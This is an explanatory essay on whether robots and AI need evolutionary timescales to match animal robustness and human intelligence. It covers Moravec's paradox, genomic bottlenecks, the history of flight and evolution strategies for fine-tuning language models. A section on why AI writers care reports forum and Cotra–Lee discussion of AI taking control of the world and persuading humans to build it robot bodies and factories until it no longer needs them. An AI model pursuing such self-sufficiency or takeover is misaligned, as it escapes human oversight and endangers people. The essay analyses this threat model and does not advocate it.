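# Evolution versus directed design as routes to capable intelligence and resilient robots

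## What the dispute is about

People who forecast what machines will be able to do often argue from evolution. Animals can run over rough ground, keep going when hurt, and heal, and humans can also think. These abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Some conclude that robots won't be as robust as humans any time soon, because that kind of robustness takes evolutionary time to produce. Others reply that engineers, unlike evolution, can work toward a goal, so the time evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers will need, and a few decades could be enough.

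Arguments for both evolution and directed design appear in remarks by one team of five scientists and engineers, who published a comparison of running robots and running animals in 2024. In Simon Fraser University's *Why can't robots outrun animals?* (2024), the physiologist Max Donelan lists feats that no robot of the time could match: wildebeest migrate thousands of kilometres over rough terrain, mountain goats climb cliffs, and cockroaches lose a leg without slowing down. His co-author Sam Burden, an engineer, expects robots to improve faster than animals did "because evolution is undirected", but adds that evolution has "a massive head start". Another co-author, Kaushik Jayaram, sounds less optimistic in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024). He finds it "confounding" that two centuries of engineering have sent spacecraft to Mars but have not produced robots significantly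 better than animals at moving through natural environments.

These remarks are consistent with each other. The head start concerns how far ahead animals are, and direction concerns how fast engineers can catch up. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on it, that evolution spent 500 million years on the abilities in question and that engineers have to cover the same ground. To finish in 50 years they would have to go ten million times faster than evolution did. If they go only ten thousand times faster, they need 50,000 years. So "millions of years" settles nothing until someone says how much faster directed design is, and "evolution is undirected" settles nothing until someone says how much direction is worth. (Engineers may also not have to cover the same ground. They have animals to copy, and they can skip most of what evolution produced along the way.)

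### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. It involves no foresight. In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, the psychologist Wasserman (2025) recounts that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered the process independently of Darwin, disliked the word "selection" because it suggested a chooser. Wallace argued that nature mostly exterminates the worst variants. It's still useful to describe natural selection as a search, as long as this isn't taken to mean that someone is searching.

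A search explores a design space, the set of all possible designs of a given kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are $20^L$ possible chains of length $L$. For a length of 1,000, that is $20^{1000}$, or about $10^{1301}$, which *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* points out is too many for the universe ever to explore. The design space of a robot contains every pairing of a body with a controller, the program that moves the body. No search, directed or not, can try every design in spaces like these. Searches differ in how they get from the designs already tried to the next ones.

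The usual picture for this is the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It is a map on which similar designs lie near each other and height shows how well each design does, which in biology means how well it reproduces. Mutation places some offspring a small step away from their parents. Offspring that land higher leave more descendants, so the population moves uphill over many generations. For the protein of 1,000 amino acids, a single substitution can lead to any of 19,000 neighbours (1,000 positions, 19 alternatives at each), which is a tiny fraction of all possible sequences.

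If every neighbouring design is worse than the present one, selection keeps the population where it is, even when a much better design could be reached by passing through worse ones. Robot designers face the same problem. Bongard (2014) notes that the space of body and brain pairings has many of these local optima.

The picture misleads in some ways, though. Real landscapes shift as climates change and other species evolve. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a ridge may connect two peaks that look separate in a drawing, so populations may get stuck less often than the drawing suggests. According to *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, evolution also constructs some of the spaces it moves through, so there isn't always a fixed space to search. This complicates comparisons between the speeds of evolution and engineering, which assume that both search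 roughly the same space.

### What makes a search directed

A search is directed to the extent that goals, models or gradients determine what it tries next. The biologist François Jacob, whom Wasserman quotes, compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works to a plan and foresees the product.

With a goal, an engineer can put up with a prototype that performs worse than the old machine because it leads somewhere better. In nature a variant that does worse now tends to leave fewer offspring now, whatever its great-grandchildren might have become. With a model, such as a stress calculation or a simulation, the engineer can reject a design without building it. A gradient gives the direction of steepest climb. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, computes how the error $E$ would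 respond to a small change in each parameter of the system and then moves all the parameters together so as to reduce it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla E(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\nabla E$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Mutation has no counterpart to $\nabla E$. It produces changes without regard to whether they are improvements, and selection sorts them afterwards.

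Most real design falls between evolution and directed design. Wasserman argues that human invention involves far more blind trial and error than inventors like to think. One of the examples is the violin, whose sound holes changed from simple circles to the familiar f-shape over several centuries, in steps so small that no maker could have had the final form in mind. But Wasserman also grants that writing, diagrams and prototypes gradually turned tinkerers into engineers, which concedes most of the case for directed design. Evolutionary algorithms combine the two as well. These are computer searches that generate variants blindly, score them by a measure a person has chosen, and breed from the best.

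Directed design also has drawbacks. David Howard, a roboticist quoted in CSIRO's *Robots of the future more R2D2 than C3PO* (2019), thinks evolution "searches a much wider design space" than human designers do and finds solutions that wouldn't occur to them. A goal also helps only if someone can measure progress towards it. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) admits that roboticists lack adequate measures of agility and robustness, and writes that "in the absence of metrics, engineering becomes art." So engineers' advantage may be weakest on robustness, the property this dispute is about.

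### Four meanings of "human-level resilience"

Robustness means maintaining performance when the body, the load or the surroundings change. Resilience means robustness plus the ability to recover after damage, by adapting or by repair. Not everyone uses the words this way. *Resilient Control* (2020) says that control engineers often conflate them. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) reserves "resilience" for systems that reorganise themselves to cope with shocks their designers never modelled. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats robustness as one component of resilience, along with adaptability, survivability and recoverability. Under any of these definitions, someone who says that robots lack human-level resilience could mean any of four things.

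The mildest criticism is that robots tolerate disturbance badly. A hiker who puts on a heavy rucksack leans forward and shortens her stride but keeps walking. This fits the biological notion of robustness in *The bottom–up approach to defining life*, in which the function persists while the state can vary. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the counterpart is a humanoid trying to turn a door handle while a person interferes to test it. The robot should detect that the task isn't going to plan, then try again, change its grip, or stop and do something else.

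Recovering from damage can mean repairing it or working around it, and there is no reason to expect these two abilities to be equally hard to build. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, includes the example of a cut finger, which heals. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) considers a legged robot with a broken leg. All its motors and sensors still work, so it has no easy way to sense what is wrong. The leg stays broken, and the robot has to find a way of walking that suits the body it now has.

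In the same debate, Lee compares how long humans and robots can work without support. He says a human body, given the right inputs, can work for 10, 20 or 30 years, while his example robot, a prototype, runs for an hour or two before its battery is flat and needs repairs after a few days of use. Humans still need some support, including food, sleep and the occasional doctor. Engineers measure part of this endurance with the mean time between failures, the average operating time before a machine breaks down.

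The most demanding meaning is self-sufficiency, the ability of a population of machines to power, repair and reproduce itself without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing for this by asking whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would need to run the power plants, chip factories and mines, as well as the robots that maintain all of these. The nearest robot example, described in the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, is very partial. A "mother" robot designed, built and tested small "children" in about ten minutes each, but people had made the parts.

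A machine could have one of these abilities without the others. Robots that run for thirty years but cannot build other robots would still depend on people to replace them. Lee concedes that an AI civilisation that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could manage with robots that break down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. So even if evolution needed a very long time to make the human body durable, a robot population may not need individual robots that tough to be self-sufficient.

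### Intelligence is a separate question

The phrase "matching humans" also covers both intelligence and bodily resilience, and an argument about evolution may hold for one but not the other. A controller or a language model is software, so engineers can copy it, run many versions side by side and adjust all of its parameters at once. They have to build a metal elbow joint before they can find out how it wears, and some kinds of wear show up only after long use. Directed design could therefore be enormously faster than evolution at producing intelligence but only moderately faster at producing bodies.

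Evolution produced tough, self-healing bodies in a vast number of lineages but human-level intelligence in only one, so someone who takes rarity as a sign of difficulty should worry more about the intelligence. Cotra and Lee disagree on the related question of why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards thinking the main reason is their brains, while Lee puts more weight on hands, reliability and the cost of repairs.

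### Why writers on AI care

The answer bears on whether advanced AI would depend on human labour, and for how long. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AIs live in symbiosis with humans and would be committing mass suicide if they exterminated humanity, because the electricity stops without people. The commenters mostly accept that this is true today but deny that it will stay true. One says that humans are "basically just fleshy robots" who handle their own maintenance and reproduction, and suggests that an AI could persuade people to build it a general-purpose robot body, use such bodies to maintain and power itself, and then have them build a factory for more. Another asks what follows if automating the whole supply chain takes thirty years, after which the AIs would no longer need people.

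The author replies that robotics will succeed eventually, but much later than AI that runs in the cloud, and agrees that AIs will at some point stop needing humans. The two sides still disagree about when that will happen and whether AIs would mean humans any harm. The post gives no reason to think that point is far off. The slowness of evolution would be a reason if that argument worked, but nobody in the thread makes it.

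Cotra cares about the date for a similar reason, since AIs that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. But she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs, so their dependence would not guarantee human safety. She thinks self-sufficiency will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

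The two sides of the evolutionary argument part on these questions:

- How efficient is natural selection as a search? If it wastes most of its time, the length of time says little about how hard the problem was.
- What does one success on Earth prove? Only a planet where evolution did produce intelligence has anyone on it to ask, so the success may be less informative than it looks.
- Is there more than one kind of brain that supports complex thought, or did everything hang on the route that led to humans?
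- Does the speed of directed design carry over from software to bodies, where tests are slow and robustness is hard to measure?
- How good do the machines have to be? Matching a human is one standard, matching an ant is another, and a population that merely keeps itself running might need neither.

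## The argument that robustness takes evolutionary time

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) looked at how long each stage in the history of life took. He dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago and photosynthetic plants to a billion years later. He puts the first fish at about 550 million years ago, mammals at 250 million and primates at 120 million. Humans in roughly their present form go back 2.5 million years, writing less than 5,000, and expert knowledge a few hundred. Some of these dates are off, and he also puts dinosaurs about 90 million years too early, but the errors don't affect his argument. His paper *Intelligence without Representation*, from the same period, has the same timeline.

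Brooks concluded that language, expertise and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He used "essence" to mean the ability to move around in a changing environment and to sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought this part was much harder because it took up most of evolutionary time.

The dates don't quite support that as they stand. More than four fifths of the 3.5 billion years passed before the first vertebrates appeared, and engineers can skip most of what evolved in that time, since a robot doesn't need cells or photosynthesis. A fairer comparison would start 550 million years ago. Even then the imbalance remains, because on Brooks's dates humans have existed for less than half a percent of the time since.

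Brooks also argued against another explanation of the timeline, that progress sped up at the end because symbols were the key invention. If that were so, AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots that relied on symbolic reasoning did worse than robots that connected sensing directly to action. His own robot Allen had one layer of control that avoided obstacles, a second that made it wander and a third that steered it towards distant places. A similar three-layer program for two toy cars called Tom and Jerry fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

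That was reasonable evidence in 1990, but it's weaker now that language models, which learn mostly from text and have no bodies, can prove new theorems. Brooks seems to have been right that reasoning would be easier to build than competent movement, but wrong that reasoning needed a body first.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had been arguing from evolution for longer. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) observes that almost all natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers wanted are large animals that move around. *Robots That Rove* adds the examples of plants, which thrive without moving and show no sign of intelligence, and octopuses, which are clever relatives of mostly stationary shellfish.

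Moravec's better-known claim came from a surprising laboratory result, which he describes in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs on these machines performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec generalised from cases like this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

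He attributed this to evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, he wrote, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing and walking easier than arithmetic because their brains are much better at them. He estimated that an average computer of around 1990 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic but a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

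The paradox ranks abilities by difficulty without implying how long the difficult ones will take. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) provisionally accepted that evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty. He still expected robots to catch up within decades, because he estimated they were developing about ten million times as fast as animals had.

### What animals can do before they learn anything

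A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses such cases to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Other things being equal, selection favours this because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest.

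An artificial network usually starts from random connections, so its training has to replace both an animal's evolution and its lifetime of learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for this training as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples. If he is right, it's misleading to compare a robot's training with a toddler's first year of practice, because the toddler inherits the results of a much longer process of evolution.

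There is a limit on how much an animal can inherit, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections in all. Naming the target of one connection takes about $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, and each can carry two bits. So a full wiring list would exceed the capacity of the genome by a factor of

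$$\frac{10^{14} \times 37}{3 \times 10^{9} \times 2} \approx 600{,}000$$

A worm with 302 neurons can inherit a complete wiring list, but a mammal can inherit only rules for wiring, such as a pattern that repeats across the cortex. Zador thinks this may be an advantage, because rules general enough to fit in the genome are more likely to work in new situations.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, the economic forecaster Ege Erdil (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. Since the genome is too small to specify the strengths of the brain's connections, he thinks evolution produced an architecture, a learning method and some basic instincts, and that the rest is learned within a lifetime. This is plausible for language or mathematics, but a colt can walk within hours of birth, so Zador seems to have the better case on walking.

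Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate a large one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small network to the result, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle. On handwritten digits, a small network with 1,973 parameters generated a large one with 636,010, which recognised 94% of the digits before any further training. A fully trained network recognises about 98%, and guessing gets 10%.

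They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With ordinary training, it often learned odd tricks, such as sliding on its chin. A cheetah that inherited a network compressed fivefold through the genomic bottleneck ran properly on its first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by half, it did badly at first but adapted much faster than one that inherited an uncompressed network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports that networks generated this way withstand perturbation better than directly trained ones. These results are some evidence that inherited structure contributes to robustness, though only in small networks and at compressions far short of 600,000-fold.

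These experiments also weaken the case for a long wait. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the "evolution" and the "learning", and they describe real evolution as relatively slow and inefficient, successful because it works on huge numbers of individuals in parallel. Zador likewise allows that artificial evolution may be much faster than the natural kind. Machines may have to acquire what evolution put into the genome, but they can acquire it by other means. It also can't be more than about a gigabyte. (This doesn't make it easy to find. A short password can take a very long time to guess.)

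### The size of the head start

How much searching evolution did depends on the number of trials as well as the number of years. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) roughly estimate that there have been 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. There have been about 1,000 times as many humans as robots of all kinds, and perhaps a quintillion ($10^{18}$) times as many insects. Animals also get more practice. An adult human takes roughly 10,000 steps a day for decades, while most robots don't last long and spend most of their time standing still.

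Given how few robots there have been, Burden and colleagues conclude from these numbers that robots have improved markedly faster than animals did. The numbers may not measure how much work roboticists still have to do, since they are compatible with both a very hard problem and a very wasteful search.

With the head start included, the argument looks like this:

1. Animals have been under strong selection for sensing, moving and surviving for around 500 million years, and humans have been under selection for abstract reasoning for a tiny fraction of that.
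2. Most of that time went into improving these older abilities, so living animals are the product of an enormous amount of optimisation.
3. An ability that took so much optimisation is hard to produce by any method, including engineering.
4. Therefore robots will need a very long time to become as robust as animals.

Brooks, Moravec and Zador supply the first two premises and something like the third, but none of them draws the conclusion in these works. Brooks thought building simple robots and adding to them could lead to "vastly more ambitious systems", and Moravec expected success within decades. Their premises imply a very long wait only if engineers can't search much faster than evolution did, which none of the three believed.

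They also wrote about perception and movement, and hardly mentioned healing or wear. The argument extends naturally to healing and wear, since animals have had to survive injuries for as long as they have existed. But the evidence they offered, such as robots that fumbled with blocks, was about control.

### Does taking long mean being hard?

The second premise assumes that evolution was making progress on the problem for most of that time. This could be false in several ways.

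Some evolutionary changes may have to wait until the environment changes. Large, active animals, for example, need plenty of oxygen and could not have evolved before there was enough of it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the timing of human origins depended on a sequence of such environmental windows, rather than on a series of very improbable steps. If so, much of the elapsed time reflects the Earth's history and is weak evidence of how hard it is to design an animal.

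Evolution may also produce little change until an opportunity arises. Changes in body form over deep time tend to come in bursts. According to *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, a trait can change quickly for a few generations and then barely change for over a million years. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* describes models in which selection keeps a species near a local optimum until a rare, large shift, possibly when the species enters a new way of life. But *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* finds that the main animal body plans arose over tens of millions of years, at peak rates only about ten times the background rate. That looks more like sustained change, but it's still a small part of 550 million years.

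Sometimes the delay is for a rare mutation. *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* discusses long periods of stasis that end when an unusual variant finally appears and spreads. This is a real difficulty, but it's a difficulty for a search that has to wait for chance to produce the variant. An engineer who can see what change is needed can simply make it. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), where he objected that not every possible design is one that evolution could have reached. (He was arguing against copying animals' neural networks, which turned out to be a good idea. The general point stands anyway.)

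Finally, a trait can be old without having been under much selection. Erdil's example is communication. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it. Computers now exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore amends Moravec's explanation to say that we should expect an ability to be hard for machines only if it is both old and valuable for reproduction. The ability must also have had room to improve, since a design that reached its optimum early gains nothing from another 300 million years of evolution.

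Defenders of the argument can reply that sensing and moving meet Erdil's conditions better than anything else. In Moravec's view, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years without a break. The standard also kept rising. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists a stepwise escalation of predation among the long-term trends in the history of life, and prey that face better predators need to run and dodge better. The evidence of stasis doesn't refute this, because much of it concerns body size and shape, and an animal's nervous system could keep improving for millions of years while its skeleton stayed much the same.

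This reply refutes the objection that nothing was happening, but it only explains why animals set such a high standard. It doesn't establish how much faster engineers can reach that standard than evolution did.

Vision is the clearest test, because it is as old as running and has been under equally constant selection. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until 2012 and 2013, when deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Recognising objects is only part of what animals do with their eyes, but it is a large part, and computers acquired it within a few years.

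Narayanan also objects that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes it seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines. This is a good objection to the popular slogan, but a weaker one to Erdil's version, which compares old abilities with new ones.

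### Minds soon, bodies later

Many people who reject the full argument accept a milder one, that machines will match human minds fairly soon and human bodies much later. Erdil, for example, expects AI to take over much of the abstract work in mathematics, research and software before it can replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The LessWrong post on AI's dependence on humans also takes this view, and Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robot hardware support it, though neither the post nor Lee argues from evolution.

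The order of events so far fits this argument, since fluent chatbots came before general-purpose household robots, and AI systems proved famous conjectures in mathematics during 2026. But another explanation, which Erdil includes in his account, is that engineers had an enormous supply of text to train on and nothing comparable for physical work. The gap could last a long time if evolution is the main reason robots lag, but if the main reason is data, it could close quickly once enough robots, or good enough simulations, are producing that data. Narayanan, who doubts that superhuman reasoning is close, calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics can't have a sudden breakthrough of its own.

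## The argument that directed design searches faster

Burden and colleagues argue that engineers can search faster than evolution did because they can try more kinds of design, spread improvements further and pool experience across machines. Engineers can also copy finished solutions, which has probably mattered most for language models.

### Advantages that engineers have

Animals must survive to pass on their genes, so each generation can depart only a little from one that already works. Engineers, however, can build machines that couldn't survive on their own. In the early 1980s Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, built a one-legged robot that had to keep hopping to stay upright and drew its power through a tether. No animal could live like that, but Raibert used the robot to work out how to balance a running machine, then applied the method to robots with two and four legs.

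Engineers also learn from machines that fail completely, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants to improve on it. SpaceX lost four Starship prototypes in a row, during or just after test flights, between December 2020 and March 2021. It landed the next one in May.

Improvements also spread further in engineering than in evolution. Burden and colleagues point out that an adaptation that helps a cockroach run does nothing for a cheetah. Powered flight evolved separately four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Engineers, however, reuse parts in machines that have almost nothing in common. Carmakers needed cheap acceleration sensors to trigger airbags, and the same kind of sensor now helps phones, drones and legged robots track which way is up. Reuse works better for parts than for whole designs, though. A new motor changes a robot's weight and balance,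 so the team has to adjust much of the rest of the design.

Robots can also pool their experience. In 2016 researchers at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects over two months. The arms made about 800,000 attempts, and a single network learned from all of them. Simulated robots are cheaper. In 2021 a team from ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a controller on 4,096 simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once. After about 20 minutes of training, the simulated robots could walk over uneven ground, and the controller then worked on the real robot. Burden and colleagues note that only resources such as the number of researchers, robots and servers limit this advantage.

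The remaining advantage of directed design is that it can copy existing solutions. The six-legged robot RHex, from around 2000, owes its springy legs partly to studies of running cockroaches, and its designers didn't have to retrace how cockroaches evolved to run. Language models are the extreme case. Their developers used gradient descent to train networks to predict the next word in trillions of words of human writing, without recreating the conditions in which humans evolved speech and reasoning. That writing records the results of a great deal of thought, so the networks could learn from them directly.

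Designers who copy an existing solution skip the search for it rather than searching faster. The quick progress of language models is therefore weaker evidence about search speed than it seems, because evolution and human culture had already done part of the search. Copying also requires a source that designers can use. Biologists can read an animal's genome, but it contains instructions for growing tissue from cells, which robot makers don't have. There is also no body of data on how tendons adapt to load that compares to what the internet provides for language models.

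### Powered flight

People who expect engineers to be faster than evolution usually cite flight. Insects were flying by about 325 million years ago, more than 200 million years after Brooks dates the first fish. George Cayley drew a machine with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. By this crude measure, engineers were about two million times faster.

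The Wrights had every advantage described above. Late in 1901 they spent a few weeks testing up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel, and most of those shapes would never have carried anyone. They could build a light petrol engine because carmakers had been improving such engines for years. Watching birds helped Wilbur Wright think of steering by twisting the wings. The brothers also knew not to copy flapping, because earlier inventors had tried it without success.

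The analogy with flight has two weaknesses. The factor of two million compares a deliberate engineering project with 200 million years of evolution, which had no goal of producing flight. More importantly, an aeroplane does only part of what a bird does. It is faster and carries far more, but it needs a runway, fuel deliveries and mechanics, and it can't land on a branch in a gusty wind or heal a damaged wing. More than 120 years after the Wrights' first flight, no machine does everything a sparrow does. The history of flight suggests that engineers can quickly reach a function by a different route, but it is much weaker evidence that they can quickly match an animal's robustness.

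Aircraft designs were also easy to evaluate. The Wrights could measure lift and drag on a model, and anyone could see whether the full-size machine stayed up.

People cite flight because engineers succeeded at it. Self-reproducing machines would be an equally fair example, since every bacterium reproduces itself and John von Neumann was analysing how a machine might do so in the late 1940s. Nobody has yet built a machine that can make all of its own parts.

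### What a gradient is worth

Direction is easier to measure in computing, where one can count trials. Mathematicians who study optimisation classify methods by the information they get from each trial. The least informed methods get only a measure of how well the design did. Others also get the gradient, which consists of one slope for each parameter.

A designer who knows how the problem is built can do better still. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by the mid-1980s theorists had worked out how many trials a method needs if the problem is a black box that returns only values and slopes. Yurii Nesterov, whose work the paper surveys, then helped develop methods that beat those limits by using the problem's internal structure. The limits still hold for methods that treat the problem as a black box. Engineers can often look inside, but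 natural selection can't, because it acts only on how many offspring each variant leaves.

Suppose a design has $n = 1{,}000$ adjustable parameters, and each trial gives the design's error. The obvious way to find the slope of the error with respect to each parameter is to change one parameter at a time, which takes 1,001 trials, one for the original design and one for each change.

If the design is a neural network, or anything else that a computer calculates step by step, there is a much cheaper way. The computer runs the calculation once and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error, using the chain rule to find how much each intermediate result contributed. One backward pass gives all 1,000 slopes. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the whole procedure takes less than six times as many operations as one evaluation, and typically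 two to three times, however large $n$ is. On a test function with 50 variables, the survey measured a cost of about 2 evaluations for this method and 29 for numerical differentiation, which changes the variables one by one. With a single variable, numerical differentiation was actually the cheaper of the two. (The backward pass also needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results.)

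An evolutionary algorithm can estimate the same slopes from random changes. Evolution strategies, the kind that researchers now use on large networks, make $N$ variants of a parent by changing all its parameters at once. Call the random change in variant $i$ $\epsilon_i$, and its score, measured relative to the other variants, $Z_i$. The parent then moves by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

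where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The parent moves towards the changes that did well and away from those that did badly.

Each random change has one component along the gradient, which is useful, and 999 components in other directions, which aren't. When the algorithm averages over many variants, the useful components add up and the others partly cancel. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that on a smooth slope the ratio of noise to signal in the resulting step is

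$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{N}}$$

With 1,000 parameters, it takes about 1,000 variants just to make the noise equal to the signal.

The noise does harm because a step in a useless direction can take the parent downhill. If the landscape curves equally in all directions and the step size is well chosen, one generation achieves about $N/(N+n-1)$ of the improvement from one exact gradient step. Matching that step therefore takes about $N+n-1$ trials in total:

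| Method, with 1,000 parameters | Noise relative to signal | Share of one gradient step | Cost of matching one gradient step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 variants per generation | 5.8 | 3% | about 1,030 trials |
| 1,000 variants per generation | 1.0 | 50% | about 2,000 trials |
| 100,000 variants per generation | 0.1 | 99% | about 101,000 trials |
| Exact gradient | 0 | 100% | as much computing as 2 or 3 trials |

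So using the gradient speeds up the search by a factor of roughly 350 to 500 here, and the factor grows in proportion to $n$. For a network with a billion parameters, it would be in the hundreds of millions.

This is a saving in trials, which isn't always a saving in time. Someone with 1,000 computers could test 1,000 variants at once and need only two generations to match one gradient step. Evolution had enormous populations too, so the number of trials it used says little on its own about how long it had to take. (Natural selection doesn't average mutations in this way, so its speed needs a separate calculation.)

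### Thirty variants for billions of parameters

By this reasoning, evolution strategies should be hopeless for large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune models that others had already trained on text, with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The task was a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player has to reach a target number by arithmetic, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues used 30 variants per generation, while earlier work had used thousands or more on much smaller networks.

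Evolution strategies worked on all seven models. One model, with three billion parameters, went from solving 10% of the puzzles to solving 60.5%. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of training, reached 32.5% at best, even though the researchers tuned its settings for each model and used a single group of settings for evolution strategies on all of them.

This result doesn't quite show that evolution beats an exact gradient, because both methods were working from noisy estimates. A puzzle answer is either right or wrong, so a backward pass can't compute a gradient directly from its correctness, and reinforcement learning has to estimate one from sampled answers. It is still unclear how 30 variants could be enough.

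The most likely answer is that most directions don't matter. For a model with seven billion parameters and 30 variants, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each step goes about 15,000 times further in irrelevant directions than in the useful one. The search would fail if the landscape curved strongly in every direction. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that fine-tuning landscapes curve strongly in only a few directions and are nearly flat in the rest, so the model can drift a long way in the flat directions without getting much worse. In the calculation above, $n$ then becomes roughly the number of directions that curve strongly. If that number were 20, for example, then 30 variants would be plenty.

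Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also showed that fine-tuning a pretrained model works almost as well when the search is limited to far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) mentions researchers who taught a model to reason about mathematics by updating only 13 parameters. The drift isn't completely harmless, however. Liang and colleagues found that scores often rose, peaked and then fell as training continued, and they think the fall comes from noise building up in the nearly flat directions.

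Dailey and colleagues also found that, partway through training a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 variants in a generation typically scored worse than their parent. The parent kept improving anyway. Random changes of that size nearly always do damage, but some do less than others, and the algorithm uses those differences to choose a direction and take a much smaller step that way. When the researchers made the changes small enough for some variants to beat the parent, training went worse because noise obscured the differences between variants.

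Evolution strategies borrow random variation from evolution but use it to estimate a slope. They can therefore improve a language model even when every variant they test is worse, by moving its parameters away from the worst variants. An animal lineage cannot do this. If all of an animal's offspring are worse than it is, the next generation is worse, and no descendant can inherit the opposite of a mutation that killed a relative. The success of evolution strategies on language models is therefore weak support for natural selection.

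Some researchers doubt that the result generalises. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all of a language model's parameters this way becomes ineffective and unstable, and proposes searching a small space built from descent directions instead. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the population needed depends on how fine-grained the score is and how the algorithm normalises it. In some of its experiments, a population of two worked only without normalisation.

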